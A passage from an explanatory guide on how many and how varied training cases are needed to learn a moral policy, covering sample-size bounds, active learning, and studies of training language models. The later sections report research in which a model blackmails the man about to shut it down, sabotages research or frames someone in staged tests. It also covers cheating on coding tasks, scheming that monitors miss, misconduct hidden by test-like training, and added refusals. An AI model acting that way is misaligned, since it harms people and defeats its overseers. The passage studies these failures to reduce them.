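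Inferring rules can take less data than fitting weights, but the data must be cleaner. The logical search has to cover every accepted choice, so a single mistaken answer becomes part of the policy. If the ethicist had given the wrong answer about the patient who believed the rumours, the rule would have been that doctors should challenge misinformed patients even when the treatment they refuse offers only minor relief. A weighted model can treat one odd answer among many as noise, which helps because people waver on controversial cases.

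Decision trees also become unwieldy when many small considerations add up. Clifford and colleagues proved that the size of a tree that reproduces a majority vote among principles grows exponentially with the number of principles. With 31 principles, such a tree needs at least 32,768 end points, while a tree that takes the principles in order of priority needs only 63. A researcher who keeps the tree small enough to read will therefore tend to find an order of priority, whether or not people use one.

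### Signs that a rule is wrong

One warning sign is that several different rules fit the choices equally well. If each level of harm counted for one point instead of two in the points scheme for refused treatment, the scheme would still give the right answer in all four training cases. This new scheme differs from the learned rule in only one of the 18 combinations, where the refusal is not fully autonomous, treatment would prevent some harm, and there is no benefit to lose. In that case, the doctor should try again under the learned rule but accept the refusal under the new scheme.

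Anderson and colleagues took their rule as support for the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that the duty to avoid harm is stronger than the duty to do good. But the rival rule, which counts harm and benefit equally, also fits the four training cases, so those cases alone can't support Ross's view. To choose between the rules, the researcher has to ask ethicists about the one case where the rules give different answers.

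Written principles have the same problem. Clifford and colleagues found that quite different lists of principles could reproduce people's choices about equally well. A researcher can draft several lists from different samples of the same choices, find new cases where the lists lead to different answers, and ask people about those cases.

The other warning sign is a fluent principle that predicts held-out choices no better than a simple baseline. Fluency alone is no evidence that a principle explains the choices. For a list of principles, the obvious baseline is the same model without the list. For kidney cases, the researcher can also try a single-feature rule, such as always choosing the patient who would gain more years of life.

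A principle that predicts people's choices may not be their reason for making them. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of choosing the response that is too long. In two large collections of chatbot preferences, it matched about 57% of the choices to which it applied. Presumably few people meant to reward padding. They may have liked the extra detail in longer answers, or not read to the end. An AI that followed the principle would pad its answers anyway, so the people who made the choices should see the principle before an AI learns from it.

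## How many cases a policy with named features needs

MedEthEx needed only four cases because just 18 combinations of scores were possible and the ethicists agreed on the answers. Most builders have more features and less agreement about the answers. The number of cases they need depends on how many policies could still be right, how much error they can tolerate, and how much the cases overlap.

### Counting the possible rules

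Suppose a kidney dataset records three yes-or-no features: whether a patient is under 40, has dependants, and would gain at least 15 years of life. A priority rule puts the features in order and gives each a direction, which determines whether a "yes" counts for or against the patient. The rule compares two patients on the first feature in the order on which they differ. For example, one rule favours the patient who would gain at least 15 years, then the one with dependants, then the one under 40. Three features have 6 possible orders and 8 combinations of directions, so there are 48 rules.

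This calculation assumes that one of these rules produced all the answers. The builder draws cases at random and keeps every rule that fits all the answers. A bad rule could fit by luck, but one that is wrong in at least 5% of cases has at most about a 0.08% chance (0.95 to the power 138) of getting 138 random cases right. At most 47 rules can be this bad, so the chance that the builder keeps any of them is below 5%.

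The same reasoning gives a bound for any finite set of rules:

> m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here m is the number of cases, |H| is the number of rules in the set H of possible rules, and ln is the natural logarithm. The tolerated error, ε, is the share of future cases in which the learned rule may be wrong. The accepted risk, δ, is the probability of learning a rule that is wrong more often than that, so δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For 48 rules, a tolerated error of 5% and 95% confidence, the bound is (3.87 + 3.00)/0.05, which rounds up to 138 cases.

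Ten features allow about 3.7 billion rules, but the bound requires only 501 cases. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling that number adds just 14 cases. Halving the tolerated error, by contrast, doubles the number of cases. Because the bound holds for even the least helpful mix of cases, a builder can often manage with fewer.

Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, proved that for priority rules the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of features. Once the cases are collected, a simple step-by-step program can find the rule if some order of the features fits all the answers. If no order does, finding the one with the fewest mistakes is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of features grows. With ten features, a computer can still try every rule.

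### When the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that some rule in the set is right and that every answer follows it. Real respondents waver, so after 138 answers there may be no rule left that fits them all. The builder then has to pick the rule with the fewest mistakes, and the standard bound for this situation is much larger:

> m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

With the same tolerance and confidence, this comes to about 6,050 cases for three features and 20,600 for ten. The guarantee is also weaker, since it is only that the chosen rule's error rate will be within five percentage points of the best rule's in the set. If people add up many small considerations, the best priority rule might be wrong in 20% of cases. The learned rule could then be wrong in 25%, and collecting more cases would not bring that below 20%.

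The bound's other assumption is that the policy will face the same mix of cases it was learned from. Suppose young patients with few years to gain make up 2% of the training cases but 40% of the patients at one hospital. A rule that is wrong about all of these patients and no others has an error rate of 2% on the training mix, well within the limit, but 40% at the hospital, where the bound does not apply.

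### What weighted scores need

Counting doesn't work for weighted scores, because there are infinitely many possible sets of weights. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, show that the number of features can take the place of ln|H|. If respondents never waver, the number of cases needed to predict their choices is on the order of

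> (number of features + ln(1/δ)) / ε

This leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how the requirement grows but doesn't give an exact figure.

Wavering can make the task far harder. Under the logistic formula, if two patients' scores differ by 0.1, the respondent chooses the higher-scoring one only 52.5% of the time. Distinguishing this from an even split would take about 1,500 answers. Ge and colleagues proved that if the cases can all be this close or closer, the number needed may grow exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks. They also proved that the number stays manageable if the cases are well spread out and the wavering follows a standard formula such as the logistic one. A builder should therefore include plenty of cases in which one patient scores clearly higher than the other.

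Predicting choices is also easier than finding the weights. If one patient in every pair is better on every feature, anyone who counts these features in the patient's favour will choose that patient, whatever the weights are. The builder can then predict every answer and still learn nothing about how many years of life a dependant is worth. Wavering can help reveal the weights, because people waver more when the scores are close, but only if the builder has the right formula for how they waver.

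A builder who chooses the questions can avoid this problem. Suppose a respondent values a dependant at somewhere between 0 and 16 years. The builder asks them to choose between a patient with one dependant and a patient with none who would gain eight more years. Either answer halves the range, and four such questions narrow it to one year. Ge and colleagues proved that halving works for any number of features, and that the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features. When respondents waver, the method repeats each question many times and takes the majority answer. But people may remember their first answer, which would make the repeats less informative than the proof assumes.

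### Why 100 cases may be worth 27

All these results assume that the builder draws each case independently. Cases from one template are not independent, because a policy that gets the basic story wrong will tend to get most of its variations wrong too.

Suppose a builder tests a policy on 100 cases, ten from each of ten templates, and it agrees with people on 80% of them. Suppose also that the correlation between results within a template is 0.3. This means that if the policy is wrong on one case, the chance that it is wrong on another from the same template rises from 20% to 44%. The usual correction, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to safety tests of AI models, is

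> effective number of cases = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of cases, k is the number per template and ρ is the correlation. Here it gives 100/3.7, or about 27. The 95% margin of error on the agreement rate therefore grows from about 8 percentage points to 15.

Writing more variations of each template hardly helps. With 100 cases from each of the ten templates, the 1,000 cases would be only as informative as about 33 independent ones, and adding more variations could never raise that number above 34. But 100 cases spread over 50 templates would be as informative as 77 independent ones.

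The effect is large in some existing tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, so the questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

Even the corrected margin is too narrow when there are few templates. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for this kind of correction. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated grouped questions and found that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size tested. With ten templates, the builder should treat the 15-point margin as a minimum and spend any remaining money on new templates.

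### Holding out whole templates and settings

The same problem affects held-out cases. If the builder splits the cases at random, most templates will have cases in both the training data and the test set. The policy can then score well by learning how people respond to those particular stories.

To prevent this, the builder should assign all the cases from a template to either training or testing. Suppose the hospitals' dataset has 60 templates, 20 each for the online advice service, the wards and the hospices. The builder could hold out five templates from each setting, fit the policy to the other 45 and test it on the 15. To test whether the policy also works in a new setting, the builder would then refit it without any hospice cases, test it on those cases, and do the same for the other two settings.

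The results might look like this:

| Test cases | Agreement with people (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| New variations on training templates | 90% |
| New templates in familiar settings | 82% |
| A setting left out of training | 65% |

The hospitals should expect about 82% in the settings they planned for. If they later want to use the assistant in an emergency department, 65% is a better guide, though a rough one because it rests on only three settings. The 90% figure is weak evidence about new situations, but a random split would mostly measure that figure.

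A held-out set also becomes a less reliable test if the builder looks at the errors, adjusts the policy and tests again on the same cases, because those cases have then influenced the policy. The builder should therefore leave one set of templates unopened until the end.

### Testing for rare, serious errors

A policy can have a high average agreement rate and still give a few terrible answers, so the builder should count serious errors separately. Suppose the medical assistant answers 300 independent test questions with no serious errors. If its true rate of serious errors were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99 to the power 300). The builder can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. At a 1% rate, an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a year would make about 100 serious errors.

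The builder would need about 3,000 clean cases to lower the limit to 0.1%. Showing that a revised policy is safer takes even more. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 cases for each version.

Finding no errors is also weaker evidence when cases share templates. Kaur warns against putting the effective number of cases into the same formula, because the formula needs a count of independent trials. A better approach is to use a beta-binomial model, which lets the error rate vary from template to template. If the 300 cases come from 30 templates and the correlation is 0.3, this model gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 2.3%. Using the effective number of cases in the formula would give 3.6%, which is too pessimistic in this example.

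A clean result also applies only to the kinds of question in the test. Kaur points out that it puts no limit on the error rate in use without some assumption connecting the test questions to those people ask. For example, the assistant could pass every question about cancer and still fail every one about overdoses.

### Choosing each case by what it would teach

Active learning means choosing each new case according to what its answer would reveal, given the answers so far. In theory, it can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. To identify one of the 48 priority rules, a builder can first learn the directions from three questions in which the patients differ on a single feature. The builder can then learn the order from at most three more, in which each patient is ahead on one feature. Six questions are therefore enough, compared with 138 random ones. With ten features, 32 questions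 are enough, compared with 501 random ones.

But these reductions require every answer to be right, since one wrong answer eliminates the true rule. The *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) also assumes that each person has one true set of preferences and makes no errors, although some older methods allow for a limited number of inconsistent answers.

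Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated less tidy respondents. Most of these respondents used weighted scores with 3 to 15 features and answered 5 to 50 questions. The researchers tested the learned weights on 1,000 held-out comparisons. They compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. One picked the pair that was hardest to separate using the current weights. The other, a Bayesian method, picked the pair whose answer was expected to reveal the most about the respondent's preferences.

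While preferences were stable, both active methods beat random questions. The Bayesian method kept its advantage when respondents had fixed weights but sometimes made errors in their answers, even fairly large ones. It also recovered after respondents changed their minds when there were only five features. For example, when some respondents switched after ten questions to using only their most important feature, the Bayesian method was ahead of random questions again within about ten more.

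With ten features, when respondents changed their preferences late, after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes worse. The active methods had used the early questions to learn fine details of preferences that the respondent no longer held, and those answers continued to influence which questions came next. The effect was largest when the new preferences were unrelated to the old ones.

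Active learning also lost its advantage when the weights varied randomly from one question to the next. It helped little or not at all when respondents used a decision tree but the program fitted a weighted score, or when they relied on many features that were missing from the program's model.

These simulations don't show how often real people behave in each way, but some people in the kidney studies did change how they decided. Flanigan and Si's large savings from reports of indecision also came from simulated respondents with stable preferences, so the savings may be smaller when people change how they decide.

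A cautious builder can still use active learning if there are only a few features and a pilot shows that people's answers are fairly stable. The first ten or so questions can serve as practice, which the program ignores or counts for less, as Keswani and colleagues suggest. Some later questions should be random so that they test the policy fairly, because the questions active learning chooses are unusually close calls or unusual in other ways. Random questions also make it easier to notice when someone changes their mind, because the policy will start to get those questions wrong.

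### When to stop

The bounds are useful for planning, but they depend on assumptions that the builder can't fully check in advance. Once answers start to arrive, a learning curve is a better guide. It shows how well the policy predicts held-out choices as the amount of training data grows. The builder can use it as follows:

1. Before collecting any data, decide what gain would justify the cost of more cases, and set a maximum budget.
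2. Set aside two groups of whole templates. Use one to draw the curve and leave the other unopened.
3. Collect the training cases in batches, each made up of new templates.
4. After each batch, fit the policy to random selections of a quarter, a half and all of the training templates. Repeat this several times and average the results.
5. Stop when doubling the number of templates adds less than the chosen gain, both overall and in the setting where the policy does worst.
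6. Test the final policy once on the unopened templates.

Suppose the chosen gain is two percentage points and the results are these:

| Training templates | Agreement on held-out templates (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 71% |
| 40 | 77% |
| 80 | 80% |
| 160 | 81% |

The last doubling added only one point, so the builder can stop if the gain in the worst setting is similarly small. A much smaller threshold would be hard to apply. If the held-out set has 400 cases and two versions of the policy differ on 20 of them, the margin of error on the change in agreement is about two points, even if all the cases are independent.

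The curve can flatten even when the policy is poor. To find out why it has flattened, the builder can ask some people the same questions twice. If they repeat their own answers only 82% of the time, a policy that agrees with them 81% of the time has little room to improve. If they repeat their answers 95% of the time, the policy is probably missing a feature or has the wrong form, and more cases of the same kind won't help. The builder can also check the agreement rate on the training cases. If it is also about 81%, the policy is too simple to fit even the answers it was trained on. If it is 95%, the policy has learned quirks of the training templates, and new templates may still help despite the small recent gain.

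The curve barely reflects rare errors, because a mistake that occurs once in 200 cases changes the average by half a percentage point. The separate test for serious errors is therefore necessary even when the curve is flat.

### More cases or more people

With a fixed budget, the builder has to choose between writing more cases and asking more people about each one. In Miller's analysis of repeated answers from language models, the uncertainty in an average comes partly from the choice of cases and partly from the variation in answers to each case. The same split applies here, and asking more people about each case reduces only the second part.

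If a builder wants to measure how often people agree with a policy, and the share who agree is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the possible cases, Miller calculates that getting two answers to each case instead of one reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Getting four answers reduces it by half, and even unlimited answers would reduce it by only two thirds.

If new cases cost nothing, one answer per case would be best. When cases cost money, the most efficient number of answers per case is

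> √(2 × cost of a case / cost of an answer)

The 2 comes from this particular pattern of agreement, in which answers vary twice as much within a case as the average answer varies from case to case. If writing and checking a case costs $8 and each answer costs $1, the best number of answers per case is four. A budget of $1,200 then pays for 100 cases, and the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. With one answer per case, the same budget pays for 133 cases, but the margin is 8.5 points. With twenty answers per case, it pays for only 42 cases, and the margin is about 9 points.

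This calculation treats all the answers to a case as independent, but having a few people answer every case can distort the result in the same way as using a few templates. Suppose the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1. If ten people give 40 answers each, their 400 answers carry about as much information as 82 independent ones. If 100 people give four answers each, the equivalent is about 308. This correction is needed in addition to the one for templates.

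A builder who wants one policy for everybody should therefore ask many people a few questions each. A builder who wants to show each respondent their own policy and ask whether they endorse it needs many answers from each person, because four are far too few to identify even one of the 48 priority rules. A builder who needs both can give a large group a few cases each and give many more to a smaller group chosen at random from it.

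## How many and how varied cases a language model needs

The bounds for priority rules and weighted scores are no use for a language model. Even a small one has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, the model has 2 to the power 112 billion possible settings, and the first bound gives about 1.6 trillion cases for a tolerated error of 5%. Yet researchers have used only 1,000 examples to change how a model of this size responds to many kinds of harmful request.

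The bound is so far off because it treats all settings alike. A language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of human writing before anyone trains it on moral cases, and this pretraining makes some policies much easier to learn than others. In theory, the builder could replace ln|H| in the bound with ln(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives the intended policy before training on the cases. About 200 cases are then enough if p is one in a thousand, and about 470 if p is one in a billion. Nobody knows how to measure p for a real model, so these figures only illustrate why a few hundred or a few thousand cases can teach a model a lot.

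*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar idea, the persona selection model. On this view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them. If this is right, the builder's main problem is to find cases where the intended character would answer differently from characters that otherwise give the same answers.

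### From 1.7 million judgements to a few thousand

Earlier work relied on large numbers of examples. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a model trained to judge short descriptions of actions using 1.7 million crowdworker judgements from four existing datasets. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It matched the recorded judgement on 92.8% of unseen examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time.

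The total overstates how much distinct material Delphi learned from. One of the four datasets supplied 144,000 entries, but each of its stories appears twelve times, as two actions phrased in six ways. The unseen examples also came from the same sources as the training data, so the 92.8% result is weak evidence of how Delphi would handle other kinds of situation. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi was inconsistent and had picked up social biases, and they concluded that learning from the crowd's judgements needs to be corrected by general principles of justice.

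Other researchers then used Delphi in their own systems, for example to steer agents in text-based games toward social norms and to detect unsafe dialogue. More recent studies use far fewer cases to train models that can already hold a conversation.

In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) used 3,200 dilemmas for each of three pairs of values: honesty and justice, justice and autonomy, and autonomy and honesty. A language model wrote the dilemmas in 20 everyday settings, and a second model proposed corrections to about a third of them. Before training, two small Llama models chose almost at random and often picked the first option. After training, they chose the intended option in more than 98% of unseen dilemmas from the same generator and more than 90% of dilemmas that people had written.

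This policy was easy to learn because the same value always won within each set, so the models only had to recognise which option served it. The human-written test was also small, with 20 dilemmas per pair. If a model gets 18 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 70% to 97%.

Agarwal and Choudhury also tried to combine what two of the models had learned. One had been trained to put honesty above justice, and the other to put justice above autonomy. They added together the changes that training had made to the two models' parameters. The combined model should have put honesty above autonomy, but its choices were close to random. A single model trained on both sets of cases might do better. Still, a builder shouldn't assume that cases about two pairs of values will teach a model how to rank a third pair. At 3,200 cases per pair, the ten pairs in the medical assistant's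 grid would need 32,000 cases, though far fewer per pair might have worked as well.

### Two policies that fit every case

More cases don't help if they all leave the same question open. For example, if the younger kidney patient always has more years to gain, the cases don't distinguish a preference for youth from a preference for years gained. Likewise, if the honest answer is also the more formal one in every training case for the medical assistant, a model could learn either honesty or formality.

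Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested which kind of policy language models infer. In their example, a patient always picks doctors who explain the treatment options, and these doctors all happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that understands the patient's preference will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that mistakes it for a preference for family medicine will recommend only family doctors.

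Each test works as follows:

1. The researchers pair two values with two surface features. For example, one product avoids harm and adapts to its user, while the other corrects past errors and always behaves the same way.
2. They show a model 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always prefers the product that avoids harm and adapts.
3. They swap the surface features, so that the product that avoids harm no longer adapts and the one that corrects errors does.
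4. They ask the model which product the user would choose now.

If the model picks the product that avoids harm, it has followed the value. The researchers built 400 combinations from 11 values, 20 pairs of surface features and eight areas of use, such as healthcare and law. People who checked a sample matched the products to the intended values and features 98% of the time.

Nine models from 2024 and 2025 followed the deeper value in 30% of the tests, while guessing would have given 50%. The rate barely changed with the number of examples, from 31% with the fewest to 30% with 20 or 40. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the rate to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

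Every example fitted both policies equally well, so it isn't surprising that 40 were no better than five. The hospitals' cases should therefore include honest answers in casual language and evasive ones in formal language.

The 30% figure is harder to apply to training because the models only read the examples in a prompt, and nobody adjusted their parameters. Ashkinaze and colleagues also made the value and the style coincide in every example, which they call a worst case, and they accept that the value isn't always the reasonable guess. The figure may not describe newer models. But the design works for any model, so a builder can train an assistant on the hospitals' cases and then test it on cases with the styles swapped.

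### Cases like the test and cases unlike it

The most detailed evidence on what a training case should contain comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, from misbehaving in three kinds of staged situation. In one, the model can blackmail the man about to shut it down because it has read in company emails that he is having an affair. The others tempt it to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

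To reduce the model's misconduct, the researchers trained it on examples of good behaviour in situations much like the test. They had Claude generate scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. Training on these transcripts cut misconduct only to 15%.

The researchers then changed the answers by giving the model an extra instruction to think carefully, be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They removed this instruction before training. The AI resisted temptation in these transcripts too, but it was more likely to explain its values. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%. The difference wasn't just due to the number of examples, because the results were similar when every dataset was cut to 8,000 transcripts.

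In the third approach, a user, rather than the AI, faces the temptation and asks the AI for advice. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more widely without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can respond. The assistant declines to name a threshold, explains why people who know the grid should set it, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The table gives dataset sizes in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

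| Training cases | Size | Misconduct in the staged situations |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Like the test, good behaviour only | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Like the test, with values explained | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Like the test, with values explained | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice cases therefore matched the largest test-like set with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Kutasov and colleagues give the size of the advice set as 3 million tokens, which is probably between 1,000 and 3,000 cases. We base this estimate on the test-like transcripts, which averaged about 3,000 tokens, and the published advice transcript, which is less than half that long.

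Advice may not simply be a better kind of case, because the results also depended on how the answers were written. To produce each advice case, Claude wrote a scenario based on part of Anthropic's constitution, the company's model specification, and then revised it. A model drafted an answer under an instruction to follow the constitution, and Claude rewrote that answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped the revision of the scenarios, misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error of the full result. When they skipped the final rewriting of the answers, it was 19%.

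Without rewritten answers, the advice cases did little better than no extra training, and much worse than the test-like cases with values explained. The 3-million-token and 85-million-token datasets differ in both the kind of case and how their answers were produced. To separate the effects of these two differences, someone would have to rewrite the answers to the test-like cases in the same way and train on an equal amount of each kind of case.

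The evidence for training on advice is stronger on tests unlike the training data. The model trained on advice did better overall on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of test-like cases. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on test-like cases. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test can make misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

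### Documents about the policy

A builder can also train a model on text about the intended policy. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about Anthropic's constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. They trained models on this text, then briefly on ordinary conversations. Training on a large collection that emphasised the stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't written to be about blackmail.

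This took much more text than the advice did. The rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the experiments started from different models and the second counted only blackmail. The documents' effect lasted through later training with rewards, which lowered misconduct further.

Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same information presented as questions and answers. But a model can know a policy without following it. The models gave different answers when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Still, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had done more than memorise it.

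### One subject or twelve

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI studied how far training on one subject spreads to others. They combined 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, with 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. A language model wrote conversations for these combinations, each with a list of what a good answer should do and avoid. In one conversation, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which requires updating their software while most of them are working. A good answer finds the least risky way to do it and states the remaining risk.

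They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and is trained to favor the ones that score well. These conversations made up 5% of the training mixture. A comparison model had the same amount of training with none of them. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

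A model may score better on tests partly because it recognises that it is being tested. This is less likely in the 16 evaluations that used material from real conversations. The model did better on 14 of those, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

Another version took its 5% from health conversations alone. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations that had nothing to do with health, by an average of 11.3 points. One of these evaluations used programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, and the score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%. A third version, trained with no health or science conversations, improved on health questions. The gains therefore don't depend on training and testing in the same subject.

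These results don't show that 12 domains are better than one. The average gain was larger for the health-only version, but the two averages cover different evaluations. A fair comparison would require training both versions on the same number of equally good conversations and using the same evaluations for both.

The study offers better evidence about how to reward answers. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model showed no significant gain on any of ten evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. A well-chosen set of dilemmas is therefore not enough if training rewards the wrong qualities in the answers.

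The training also made the model more cautious. In everyday conversations, it refused 2.7% of requests, compared with 1.5% for the comparison model. If the hospitals' assistant changed by the same amount, it would turn away about 120 more of its 10,000 questions a year. Refusals don't explain the whole improvement. When the researchers looked only at questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

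Del Pinal and colleagues found that even a few hundred cases on one subject can have wide effects. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training, and gave it 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 responses to harmful requests. A larger model had revised the second set to fit one of four constitutions, based on good consequences, duty, virtue or subordination to human authority.

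The 500 safety examples covered many kinds of harm in the broad version, and only harassment or only illegal acts in the narrow versions. Narrow training still made the model safer on a general test and on kinds of harm that the researchers had filtered out of its training data. The models also took on the outlook of their constitutions. For example, the model trained narrowly with a constitution based on good consequences agreed more with statements about consequences than with statements about duty.

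However, the constitutions ranked differently after broad training than after narrow training. The one that made a model safest when the training resembled the test wasn't necessarily the one whose effects carried over best to other kinds of cases. Del Pinal and colleagues call this carry-over projectability, and argue that developers should measure it separately. A builder choosing between two ways of writing the answers should therefore compare them on a kind of case that neither training set contains.

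### Whether variety itself helps

Kutasov and colleagues report that varying the format of training conversations helped slightly. They added more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools to conversations in which users made harmful requests, without changing the requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the staged situations improved faster when some of the training conversations had these additions.

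*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested variety more directly, but in a monitor, a model that estimates how likely a conversation is to be unsafe and writes no answers of its own. With the threshold set so that the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, it caught 91% of unsafe conversations of a familiar kind. Across seven unfamiliar kinds, such as scheming and extreme flattery, it caught an average of 39%.

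Adding new kinds of failure to the training data sometimes helped monitors catch other kinds, but this may have been because the kinds resembled each other. To check, Feng and colleagues held out each kind in turn and compared two ways of using the other six. In the first, they trained six monitors, each on the original data plus one kind, and counted a conversation as caught if any monitor flagged it. In the second, they trained a single monitor on all six kinds together. If training on a variety of failures has a benefit beyond that of training on each kind separately, the single monitor should do better.

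It did clearly better on some kinds, including scheming and hidden use of tools, but on most kinds the two approaches caught about the same share. The comparison is slightly unfair to variety, because six monitors have six chances to flag each conversation and will also raise more false alarms. The result also may not carry over to an assistant, because a monitor learns from labels of safe or unsafe, while an assistant can learn from whole answers that include reasons. Still, it means that a builder should test whether added variety helps.

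Training a model on one value can also change how it treats others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one at a time, and measured the effect on 66 values. Suppose a model sides with honesty in 60% of the conflicts that involve it. If training on kindness raises this share to 80%, half the gap to 100% has closed, and the effect is 0.5. If the share falls to 30%, it has halved, and the effect is −0.5.

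The researchers then tried to predict these effects before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. The researchers did better using the model's internal activity. For each value, they recorded how the activity differed between answers that supported the value and answers that opposed it, then compared these differences across values. This gave a correlation of 0.45, and the highest possible for a method of this type was about 0.89. The names in a coverage plan therefore don't reliably show which values will improve together. If the hospitals train an assistant on kindness, they need to test honesty and autonomy too.

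Liu and colleagues also trained one model separately on each of 64 sets of six values. They tested each version by adding a message to the conversation that went against its values, then checking whether it returned to them. Versions trained on values with similar internal patterns tended to return more reliably, with a correlation of 0.43. This is some evidence that a set of values can be too varied, although it comes from one fairly small model.

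### Planning the hospitals' dataset

For the medical assistant, a sensible first batch would be 1,000 to 3,000 cases, roughly the size of the advice set and larger than the sets Del Pinal and colleagues used. A learning curve will then show whether to add more.

Most of the effort should go into the answers. In Maria's case, the training answer should do what the policy requires and explain why using details of her situation, such as what she has asked for and what waiting until morning would change. A second writer or model should check the answer against the written policy and rewrite it where it falls short. The reasons it gives need checking too, since they may not be the ones people had when they chose.

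The dataset should cover different conflicts, people and formats rather than more versions of one story. Some cases should have the assistant advise a nurse who is tempted to hide an error, and others should give it a chance to alter a record itself. Honest answers should vary in length and tone so that the model can't learn a style instead of honesty. The builder should keep cases that resemble the final test out of training and include ordinary questions in the test to catch needless refusals.

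Some of this advice rests on experiments that changed several things at once, and none of them separates the effect of giving reasons from the effect of better answers in general. The hospitals could test this on a small scale by writing four answers to each of 1,000 cases, one for each combination of with or without reasons and with or without careful editing. The effect of breadth is just as uncertain, because none of the studies of assistants varied the number of distinct conflicts while keeping the number of cases and the quality of the answers the same. The builder could test breadth with two sets of 1,000 cases, one covering 20 conflicts and the other 200.

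The largest gap concerns dilemmas, because none of the experiments shows how many cases it takes to teach a model when honesty should give way. Almost everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't blackmail people or cheat on programming tasks, and pretraining data contains many descriptions of decent behaviour, so a few thousand cases may be enough to bring that behaviour out. But the policy for Maria may depend on the hour, her son's wishes and how sure she is that she wants to know, and pretraining may not have given the model a character who weighs these as the hospitals' patients would. Agarwal and Choudhury did train models on dilemmas, but they fixed which value wins in each pair.

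## Measuring the policy a language model already has

Whether the hospitals train their assistant or buy a model ready-made, they need to find out what policy it has learned. A language model is in some ways an ideal respondent, because it can answer the same question hundreds of times, and in a new conversation it has no memory of its earlier answers. But its answers can depend on details few people would notice, such as which option comes first, so a single answer to each case is a poor measure of its policy.

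### A measurement procedure

The hospitals could proceed as follows:

1. Write each case in at least three wordings, and have someone else check that they all contain the same facts.
2. Present each wording with the options in both orders.
3. Ask each version many times, in a new conversation each time, with the same settings that patients' conversations will use.
4. Record whether each reply chooses an option, refuses or is unclear.
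5. Calculate how often the model chooses each option, first for each version and then across all versions.
6. Infer weights or a ranking of values from the results, and test it on held-out cases.

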